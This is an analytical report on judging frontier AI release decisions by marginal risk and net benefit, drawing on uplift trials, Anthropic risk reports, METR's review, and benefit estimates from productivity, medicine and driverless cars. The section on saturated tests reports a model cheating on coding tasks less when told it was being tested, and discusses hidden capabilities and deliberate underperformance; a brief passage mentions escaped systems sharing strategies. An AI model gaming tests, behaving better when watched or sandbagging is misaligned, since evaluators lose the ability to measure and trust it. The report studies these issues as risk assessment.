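Attackers must also be able to switch easily. Williams and colleagues think they probably can in most cases, but moving from an online service to an open-weight model can be difficult because it may require hardware and technical skill.

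Finally, attackers must gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues think this condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. For example, an attacker could ask a capable, well-guarded model to solve harmless-looking parts of a problem, then use a weaker model without filters to turn the answers into an attack.

Suppose attackers would use a new model in 100 attacks a year, and a rival's model gets the same score on every test of dangerous ability. Twenty of the attacks require both models, so they couldn't happen if the new model were withheld. In 75% of the other 80, the attackers know about the rival's model, and in 80% of those cases they could switch to it. Attackers could therefore still carry out 80 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 48 of the attacks with the rival's model. A developer that looked only at the test scores would assume they could still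 carry out all 100.

The same questions apply to benefits. A hospital may not know which other models read scans well, or its contracts and privacy rules may prevent it from switching. Criminals have fewer rules to follow, so in some fields rivals' models could replace more of the harm than of the benefit. A developer should look for evidence of this in each field, because a developer that wants to release its model may find this convenient to believe.

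### Accidents and loss of control

Williams and colleagues expect accidental harms, such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt, to increase with the number of people using a risky model. These harms don't depend on an attacker choosing between models.

Suppose a chatbot gives seriously harmful medical advice to one user in a million each year. If its release brings in 10 million people who have never used a chatbot, it adds ten cases a year, even if a rival with a billion users has the same flaw. If those 10 million people switch from the rival, the release adds none. If they switch from a product that is twice as dangerous, it prevents ten. To estimate the replaced share for accidents, the developer therefore needs to know where its users would come from.

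Loss of control also becomes more likely as more systems are released. If two systems each have an independent 1% chance of causing it, the chance that at least one does is 1.99% (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), almost double the risk from a single system. The second system adds 0.99 percentage points of risk, only 1% less than it would add if the first didn't exist, because it makes no difference only if the first causes loss of control anyway.

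The total could be higher than 2% if the systems affect each other. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies. A footnote to the blog post *marginal risk is bs* acknowledges that the total could also be lower. Developers use similar technology, so if one system turns out to be safe, the others are more likely to be safe too. If both systems would fail for exactly the same reason, the total stays at 1%.

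A commenter on the post imagined a much more dangerous situation. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI. The first to succeed determines what happens to the world, and its system has a 90% chance of killing everyone. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%, and adding the third raises it to 89.28%. The third developer's project would carry a 72% risk on its own, but it adds only 2.88 points because the other two would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. The replaced share of its harm, by the formula above, is 96%. A very dangerous project can therefore have a low marginal risk when the baseline risk is already high.

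### How small increases add up

Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the risk of catastrophe by no more than 10% compared with the models already available. Ten successive releases at that limit multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so a risk that began at 1% a year rises to about 2.6%. The first release could add only 0.1 percentage points, but the eleventh could add about 0.26, because the limit grows with the risk.

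Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to this kind of exponential growth. They reject judging each open-weight release against the previous one. The Frontier Model Forum calls the problem "risk creep".

A stricter limit on each release may not help, because developers can move at the same pace in smaller steps, as *marginal risk is bs* points out. Twenty releases that each add 5% multiply the risk by about 2.7. The number of developers matters too, since ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10% a month. A fixed ceiling on total risk avoids both problems. A ceiling of 2% a year would have barred the eighth of the original ten releases.

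*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares marginal risk to a principle in European transport regulation, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. The principle works well when a new train replaces an old one, because the total risk doesn't rise. A new AI model is usually used alongside existing ones, so it can meet the same standard and still increase the total risk.

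The net-benefit test is less vulnerable to this problem than a limit on marginal risk. If each of ten releases does more good than harm compared with the world just before it, the ten together do more good than harm compared with the world before the first. But developers could still slightly underestimate the harm each time, and those errors would add up.

The reasoning also fails if developers treat each other's future releases as certain. Suppose two companies have models that would each enable the same attack. Each company assumes that the other will release its model, so each concludes that its own release adds no harm. Both assessments look correct, but when both companies release, they make the attack possible and neither has counted any of the harm. Whether a company may reason this way is also partly a moral question about races between developers.

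Alaga and Chen recommend that developers share more information about the factors that affect risk and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That requires someone to track total risk, which no assessment of a single release does.

### Models that can't be withdrawn

Being able to withdraw a model limits the damage from a bad estimate. Suppose a model served online adds two serious break-ins a month, and the developer discovers this after three months and withdraws it. The model will have added six break-ins. If the developer had published the weights and people kept using them for three years, it could have added 72, minus any that later models would have caused anyway.

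A model that its developer can withdraw is a less dependable substitute. Customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for part of June 2026, so a rival developer that had assumed Fable 5 could provide the same benefits as its own model would have been wrong for those weeks. An open-weight model stays available, so it remains part of the baseline for every later release.

Users' ability to retrain an open-weight model also affects the estimate of gross harm. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. One skilled team can then publish the altered version for anyone to download. The framework therefore recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could make it do after retraining.

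In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for measuring the marginal risk of open models: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. They applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left the analysis incomplete.

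They also tried the method on two threats. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security flaws automatically, partly because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use AI too. They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make such images with photo-editing software, but open models made it much easier for non-experts, and users could easily remove the safeguards.

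The finding on security flaws describes models from early 2024, and AISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how far open models have advanced since. The method also covers only part of a release decision. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues said it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for what people lose if a developer doesn't release a model openly.

Later work has adapted the approach to more capable models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, co-written by the Chinese developer Z.AI, bases the level of scrutiny on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that matches them needs standardised tests, and one well below them needs only a simpler evaluation. The framework covers misuse and accidents but leaves out loss of control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence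 that releasing weights increases that risk more than a closed release would.

There is still little evidence for such comparisons. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says it remains unclear how much counterfactual risk open-weight models will pose compared with closed ones. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none, so a developer using an existing open model as its baseline will often have to run its own tests on that model.

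## Estimating the harm a release adds

The net-benefit test needs an estimate of harm, such as a number of deaths, which a model's score on a virology exam doesn't provide. To estimate the harm, an assessor considers how many people want to cause a certain harm, how likely each is to try, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. The assessor multiplies these estimates together, once for the world with the model and once for the world without it, and takes the difference. Safeguards then reduce that difference.

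The figures below are invented and describe no particular kind of attack.

| Per year | Model withheld | Model released without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that want to cause the harm | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a group tries | 1% | 1.5% |
| Attempts | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.5% | 2% |
| Successful attacks | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
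| Expected deaths | 100 | 600 |

Without safeguards, the release adds 500 expected deaths a year. The model makes each attempt four times as likely to succeed, and it also leads more groups to try. An assessor who overlooked the extra attempts would estimate only 300 added deaths.

If safeguards prevent 80% of the added harm, 100 added deaths remain, compared with 300 if they prevent only 40%. This percentage is easy to overestimate because safeguards can fail in ways that tests don't reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in filter coverage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. If filters that prevent 80% of the harm cover only 90% of the traffic, they prevent 72% overall, and the added deaths in our example rise from 100 to 140. The number would be higher still if attackers knew where the gap was.

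### From a capability to expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) works through a chain like this for one scenario, in which a lone attacker or very small group starts an epidemic. Righetti assumed that a future AI system would enable an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help attackers plan. He estimated that without safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

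Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed his analysis and made their own estimates. Their median estimate was 8,000 deaths, with a range of 550 to 250,000. Because they were reviewing his work, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 11 separate studies would be.

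Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths is also a median, but the net-benefit test requires a mean, which is much higher when there is a small chance of a very high death toll. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with Righetti's median and a range as wide as his, the mean is about 58,000 deaths. A developer that used the median would then underestimate the expected harm by a factor of about four.

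### What uplift trials measure

Uplift is the step that developers can test most directly. It is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the tools in a comparison condition. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had internet access but no Claude models, and another had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

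The internet group scored 25%. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points), 2.53 times the internet group's score. People using the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11 points), 1.70 times the internet group's score. Even with Opus 4, every participant made critical errors.

Anthropic had set 2.8-fold uplift as the threshold for stricter safeguards. That corresponds to a score of 70%, which is within the range for Opus 4 (50% to 76%), so the trial results were too uncertain to show whether the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway.

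The company didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6. It saves these expensive trials for weaker models, where the result might change which safeguards it uses. That is a reasonable way to choose safeguards, but it means a net-benefit test has no measured uplift for the most capable models.

Good plans also don't guarantee success in a laboratory. Experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge, the skill people gain through practice, limits attackers. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that assessments relying on this barrier create a false sense of security. When Anthropic studied people doing real laboratory work, it found no evidence of uplift, but people with only the internet did surprisingly well on every task, which left little room to detect an improvement. If 90% of the comparison group succeeds, for example,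 even a perfect assistant can raise the success rate by only a factor of 1.11.

A study of 2025 models, which Anthropic cited in August, found 1.42-fold uplift. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is not very worried by uplift of that size. He worries more about tenfold acceleration, and most about models enabling people to do things they otherwise couldn't.

In the example above, if the chance of success were multiplied by 1.42 and the number of attempts stayed at 20, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 142. But uplift on a single task can understate uplift on a whole project. If an attack has five independent steps and a model multiplies the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of completing all five rises almost sixfold (1.42⁵ ≈ 5.8).

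A trial that finds no clear effect rules out only effects large enough for it to detect. If nine people attempt a task with a model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Small samples remain a problem in 2026. MCNAIR's review of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 found that the human expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

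A null result for one model also cannot set an upper limit for its successors. In Anthropic's planning trial, uplift was 1.53-fold for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4, a model from the next generation. An assessor can use an old trial as a rough lower limit for a stronger model if the participants and tasks are similar, but needs new evidence for the upper limit.

### Anthropic's probability ranges

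The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) puts rough probabilities on one of its threat models: a well-resourced group, such as a state, creates a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. As thezvi reports them, the ranges are:

- a 1% to 10% chance that each group makes an attempt
- a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds
- a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident.

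Multiplying these gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate of the overall risk and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. The multiplied figures match both ends of that range if there are about ten such groups.

Anthropic expects damage at least ten times that of COVID-19. Its February edition cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. The expected loss from an event ten times as costly is $276 billion a year if its probability is 1 in 50 per decade, and $690 million a year if its probability is 1 in 20,000 per decade. Many releases would pass the net-benefit test with the lower expected loss and fail with the higher one.

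These figures are also for the total risk, so an assessor would have to estimate each probability with and without the model. thezvi similarly objects that the chance of success must depend on how much AI helps. He also thinks large states would be more likely to try than Anthropic assumes if they expected to succeed. He considers a 5% to 20% probability of use far too low, especially for accidental use, and argues that taking the top of a range doesn't account for the possibility that the whole risk model is wrong. Even so, he thinks it is reasonable for now for Anthropic to rate the overall biological risk as low but not negligible.

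Other experts have given much higher probabilities for AI risks in general. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a survey in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. However, a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic, and Anthropic's scenario would be more than a thousand times as costly, so the survey is poor evidence that Anthropic's range is too low.

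For its other threat models, Anthropic mostly gives ratings such as "low" and "very low". To weigh these risks against a number of lives saved, a net-benefit test would need at least a numerical range for each rating.

### A staff survey in place of a test

One of those threat models is automated research, in which AI advances fields such as AI development faster than society can adapt. In February, Anthropic rated the risk as very low because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do the work of its researchers. But the model had scored 0.613 on a set of research tasks, and Anthropic could rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher from those tasks only if the score was below 0.6.

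Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR criticised the key question because its lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so fifteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as fifteen who thought it was 1 in 1,000. Based on its earlier randomised trials with software developers, METR also doubted that staff could accurately judge AI's effect on their own work. It considered the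 small sample a minor issue compared with these two problems.

Five respondents had originally chosen a higher option, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers. In its original review, METR pointed out that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person never directly answered the question. METR dropped this objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR also noted that following up only with people whose answers implied high risk could bias the result, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case.

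A larger survey with better questions would still have left a gap in the argument, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. AI progress could speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the research direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use is only available after release, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model. METR's independence was also limited because Anthropic could veto publication of the review, though it made no redactions.

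### Risk models and rare events

SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, wants developers to go beyond test scores. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe scores as inputs to a risk model, which should output a probability and an amount of harm. They recommend mapping the steps from a hazard to the harm, then estimating each step and its uncertainty. One tool is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each uncertain input and calculates the result, producing a range of outcomes.

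Touzet and colleagues warn that existing estimates often overlook how the steps depend on each other. Suppose five skilled groups each have a 19% chance of trying to build a weapon and a 19% chance of succeeding if they try, while five unskilled groups each have a 1% chance of each. The average across all ten groups is 10% for each step, and multiplying these averages gives a 1% chance that a group tries and succeeds. The correct average is 1.81%, because the groups most likely to succeed are also the most likely to try.

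A better model doesn't solve the shortage of data. Ten years without an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would be 98.5% likely if the yearly risk were 0.15%, and still 90% likely if it were 1.0%, so observing such a decade would barely help distinguish Righetti's two estimates.

Developers can learn more about the earlier steps, since attempts are more common than catastrophes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes real misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026 and tries to assess how much AI increased attackers' speed, scale and depth. Such reports omit undetected attackers, so they can't give an upper limit on the number of attempts.

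Industries such as nuclear power and aviation combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI, but nobody can yet give strong guarantees about systems whose inner workings even their developers don't fully understand.

### Saturated tests and models that recognise them

A test is saturated when models do so well that it can no longer measure how capable they are. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added a harder test in which models diagnose the causes of problems its researchers had already solved. Its unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test can still measure progress for now, but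 the 85% figure is a judgement.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. In an experiment that thezvi describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by any means. The model often cheated on impossible coding tasks. When told in the instructions that the tasks were a test for cheating, it cheated significantly less and often wrote in its reasoning that not cheating was the desired behaviour.

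If a model can recognise tests and behave better in them without anyone noticing, its behaviour in tests gives only a lower limit on the harm it might do after release. Tests also give only a lower limit on its dangerous abilities if it deliberately performs badly. Anthropic lists both hidden capabilities and test awareness among the limitations of its August assessment.

### Deciding with only upper and lower limits

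An assessor who can't defend a single estimate of the harm can run the test at both ends of a plausible range. The release passes if its benefits exceed the highest estimate and fails if they fall short of the lowest. The assessor needs to know more only if the benefits lie between the two.

Suppose that in the opening example the chance of a successful attack with the model is between 0.7% and 5%. With 30 attempts a year, the release would add between 110 and 1,400 expected deaths a year before safeguards. If it would also save 400 lives a year, this range alone doesn't show whether the release would save more lives than it takes.

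In a break-even analysis using the upper limit, safeguards must prevent at least 71% of the added harm for the release to pass, since 1,400 × 0.29 is about 400. The developer can then focus on testing whether its safeguards are that good, for instance by paying outsiders to try to defeat them and checking that the filters cover all traffic. If it can't show that they are, it can look for a form of restricted access that lowers the upper limit.

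Setting every input to its worst plausible value produces an extreme limit. If five independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being worse than assumed, the chance that all five are worse is about 1 in 3 million. A simulation avoids this by varying the inputs together, but it can't account for a step that the assessor left out. The assessor should also rerun the test with a different chain of events, and treat the release as undecided if the answer changes.

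## Estimating the benefits lost by delay

A model can do a great deal of good without a three-month delay costing much. Benefits lost by delay are the value people would have gained from the model during that time and can't get from substitutes. If the benefit arrives at a steady rate, the estimate is:

benefits lost by delay = benefit per month × months of delay × share not replaced

Suppose a new model would save small firms $40 million a month in accounting costs. The developer is considering a three-month delay, and other models could provide 85% of the saving. The delay would cost the firms $40 million × 3 × 0.15 = $18 million, where 0.15 is the share of the saving that other models could not provide, averaged over the delay.

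Use of a new model usually builds up gradually, so a delay loses more benefit than the model would have provided in its first few months. Suppose the benefit is $10 million in the first month after release, $20 million in the second and so on, until a successor replaces the model at the end of the year. A release at the start of the year provides $780 million. A release three months later provides only the first nine months of benefits, or $450 million. The delay loses $330 million before adjusting for substitutes, although the first three months of an on-time release would have provided only $60 million.

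### Postponed benefits and permanent losses

Delay only postpones some benefits. If an electricity company would use the model to design a substation that is worth $10 million whenever the design is finished, a three-month delay costs about $100,000 at an interest rate of 4% a year, rather than the full $10 million.

Deaths during the delay are permanent losses. If a model would help hospitals prevent 200 deaths a month and nothing could replace it, a three-month delay would result in 600 deaths that the model could have prevented. Preventing 200 deaths a month after release would not make up for them. Similarly, releasing a defensive model later would not undo the theft of medical records during the delay.

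Economic losses can also last longer than the delay. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb, which raised output and then stopped adding to growth, from technologies that affect growth for longer. Suppose a technology raises output by 1% as soon as people get it. A three-month delay loses that 1% for three months. If the technology instead raises annual growth by one percentage point, the same delay leaves output about 0.25% lower in each later year, for as long as the faster growth continues.

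A developer should list postponed benefits, lost income and lost lives separately. Adding them together requires putting a monetary value on preventing a death, which some regulators already do.

### What users would accept to give AI up

Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated it for AI with a choice experiment. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50 to go without AI for a month. For 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025.

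The estimate has since risen to $183 billion for July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, although the value per user fell slightly after March. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier figure of $97 billion for 2024. Slides by Collis show that this figure was based on 82.3 million users and a value of $98 per user per month. The July 2025 estimate also used $98, so all the growth between the 2024 and July 2025 estimates came from the number of users.

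A few users account for much of the total. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. The researchers capped everyone's value at $500, so the true average could be higher. It could also be lower, because nobody had to give anything up and people may answer differently when the money is real.

The survey question covered all AI tools at once, which is the main problem with using the answers for a release decision. The $172 billion a year, or about $14 billion a month, is roughly what American consumers would lose if every chatbot shut down. When a developer delays one new model, consumers keep all the others. The average respondent already used 2.6 AI products, and people who used several didn't value AI significantly more than people who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may be because the tools are close substitutes for the average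 user.

The two surveys allow a rough estimate for a single model. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the monthly value per user rose by $26.50, or $2.6 billion across the 99 million people who used AI at the start. Suppose better models caused the whole increase, one new model was responsible for a quarter of it, and rivals would have replaced 80% of that model's contribution. Withholding the model would then cost American consumers 2.6 × 0.25 × 0.2 = $0.13 billion a month, which is less than 1% of the $14 billion. The quarter and the 80% are guesses, but even if both were badly wrong, the cost would be much closer to $130 million than to $14 billion.

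The surveys leave out other countries, companies' profits, and side effects such as addiction or faster scientific discovery. So a developer whose main argument for release is scientific progress can't support that argument with consumer surplus estimates.

Revenue is easier to observe than benefit, but it can understate the benefit. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers worldwide paid the main AI companies $14.2 billion in 2025, a small fraction of what AI was worth to users in the United States alone. Revenue can also overstate the benefit of a release. If a new model earns $100 million a month and $90 million of that comes from customers who switched from a nearly identical rival, most of the revenue is a gain for the developer but not for the world.

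### Why activity overstates benefit

Many developers point to productivity trials, which measure how much faster or better people work with AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that most such studies find gains of 15% to 50%, but it also cites a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% less productive. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that those programmers were working in code they knew well, and warns against assuming that gains on one task apply to every programmer or project.

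Trials may also overstate the productivity gains from AI in ordinary jobs. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that participants often get training and instructions to use the tool, while other workers may not know how to use it effectively.

Even a real gain on one task may do little for the final product. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each programmer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their output. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, to agents that work on a task alone. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all of them.

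| What the researchers counted | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, so a developer that measured the benefit of a coding model by commits would report six times the gain of one that used releases. Even releases may overstate the benefit. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A growing share of the new apps attracted almost no users. The researchers can't tell whether those apps are poor or whether users need more time to find them.

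Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing reviewers. In their model, there is then a limit to how much a stage of production can gain from unlimited output at the stage before it:

maximum output = (1 − θ)^(−1/3) times the original output

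Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the work coming into it rises by 1% from its original level. Even an infinite supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26% if θ is 0.5, and by about 115% if θ is 0.9.

The benefit lost by delaying a model depends partly on whether the model would speed up the step that limits output. If a company's code reviewers already have a month's backlog, getting a faster code-writing model a month late may not delay any of its products. A model that could take over the reviewing would be more valuable, so the company would lose more if it were delayed.

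The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where some of the missing benefit might be. It also isn't a randomised trial, so programmers who adopted AI might have become more productive anyway, although the researchers found no sign of this before adoption. Even without these problems, commits would not be a good measure of benefit.

### What economic statistics can and can't measure

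Some widely quoted figures measure spending on AI, not what people gain from using it. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Including the accompanying stock market boom raised the estimate to about 0.6%. The estimated effect of construction was small relative to the amount invested because Furman assumed that 75% of the investment went on imports.

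Neither percentage belongs in an estimate of benefits lost by delay. Data centres are part of the cost of providing AI, and companies would probably keep building them even if one model came out three months late. Furman deliberately left out any productivity gains from AI, which he thinks have begun but are "debatable and not large".

In July, Furman said that AI may have added a total of about 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026). In an economy of roughly $34 trillion, that is worth about $170 billion a year. This figure is close to the consumer surplus estimate, but the two measure different things. Adding them could count some benefits twice, since almost half of the people in the consumer survey also used AI for work.

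Other economists see even less benefit from AI in the productivity statistics. Federal Reserve researchers Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, after removing the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder.

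Forecasts also leave the size of these benefits uncertain. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, say that estimates of AI's future contribution to growth "span orders of magnitude". At the low end, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. At the high end, they cite Amodei's prediction of decades of progress within a few years.

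National statistics are too coarse to guide a decision about releasing one model. If all AI since 2019 has raised productivity by about 0.5%, nobody could detect in those statistics the effect of releasing one of many models three months earlier. The developer has to estimate the benefit for particular uses.

### Medicine

Medical benefits are often the strongest argument against delay, because patients die while they wait. But a new drug reaches patients only after years of trials, and a language model released today can't speed up most of that testing.

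Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, is a good example because AI identified both the protein it acts on and the molecule itself. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says in *AI Meets IPF* that AI has cut its average time to find a drug candidate to 13 months, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," its chief executive told reporters (Proffitt 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

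| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| AI identifies the target protein | End of 2019 |
| Mid-stage trial with 71 patients | June 2023 to August 2024 |
| First patient receives a dose in the final trial | September 2026 |
| Last patient joins | November 2028 |
| First results | December 2029 |
| Application for approval | March 2030 |
| Approval | September 2030 |

The dates after 2026 are the company's plans. Finding the target, designing the drug, testing it and getting it approved would take almost 11 years in total. In the final trial, 320 patients will each take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, a period AI cannot shorten. AI might speed up patient recruitment, which the company expects to take more than two years.

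The drug could also fail. In the mid-stage trial, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres among the 17 on placebo. With groups that small, the uncertainty ranges for the two results overlap.

Delaying a model postpones a new drug by less than the length of the delay, because researchers keep working with the tools they have. Suppose a new model would cut the time to find a drug candidate from 13 months to ten. If the model comes three months late, researchers complete 3/13 of the work at the old speed, then do the other 10/13 in 7.7 months at the new speed. They finish after 10.7 months instead of ten, so the three-month delay postpones the drug by about three weeks. If the candidate would have had to wait for a place in a trial anyway, even those three weeks may not matter.

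The loss can still be large across many drugs. Suppose each of 100 projects has a 10% chance of producing a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year. A delay of 0.7 months would cause about six expected deaths per project and nearly 600 in total, before adjusting for substitutes. Those deaths would be permanent losses, even though they would happen about a decade later. A developer that assumed every drug would arrive three months late would estimate 2,500 deaths, more than four times as many.

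Some medical uses of AI don't have to wait for drug trials. A model that helps doctors read scans could save lives as soon as hospitals start using it, so a developer should estimate that benefit separately. The estimate for drugs would also change if superintelligence could replace much of the testing, but that possibility matters more for long delays than for a delay of a few months.

### Driverless cars and the cost of waiting

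Driverless cars provide the best measurements of how deploying an AI system affects safety, and they were also the subject of a well-known argument against delay. When about 35,200 people a year were dying on American roads, some people wanted to keep driverless cars off the roads until the technology was nearly perfect. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, estimated how many more people would die because of the wait.

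RAND researchers compared total road deaths under three policies: allowing driverless cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, waiting until they were 75% safer, and waiting until they were 90% safer. They repeated the comparison under many assumptions about how quickly the cars would improve and how widely people would use them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that the most permissive policy could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. That policy also did better over 15 years in nearly all conditions, according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

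A simplified example shows where such large savings can come from. If cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of all driving, they prevent 35,200 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 352 deaths a year, or 1,760 over five years. If the experience from those five years also lets cars that are 90% safer take over half of all driving one year sooner, that prevents another 35,200 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 15,840 deaths. Most of the benefit of early deployment in this example comes from faster improvement. The case for starting early would be much weaker if engineers could improve the cars just as quickly without putting many of them on public roads.

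RAND had to rely on assumptions because few driverless cars were in use. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had data from more than 270 million miles. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. It calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, a difference of 55, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 58.

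When its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, suspending the service for a month would have led to about four more such crashes if human drivers had replaced every trip. The number would have been lower if some passengers had taken the train or another company's equally safe driverless car.

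Waymo did the analysis itself, and critics have questioned it. The Verge Today reports the objection that the cars sometimes drive empty, so there is nobody inside to injure. Waymo replies that an empty car can still injure people outside it, so empty trips alone are unlikely to explain such a large reduction.

Critics also point out that Waymo has driven far less than Americans as a whole, who drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023. The short distance matters most for deaths, which RAND modelled. At roughly 35,200 deaths per 3.2 trillion miles, human drivers would cause only about three deaths in 270 million miles. A car as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 5% chance of causing none over that distance. The injury data is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer, but it can't give a precise number of lives saved.

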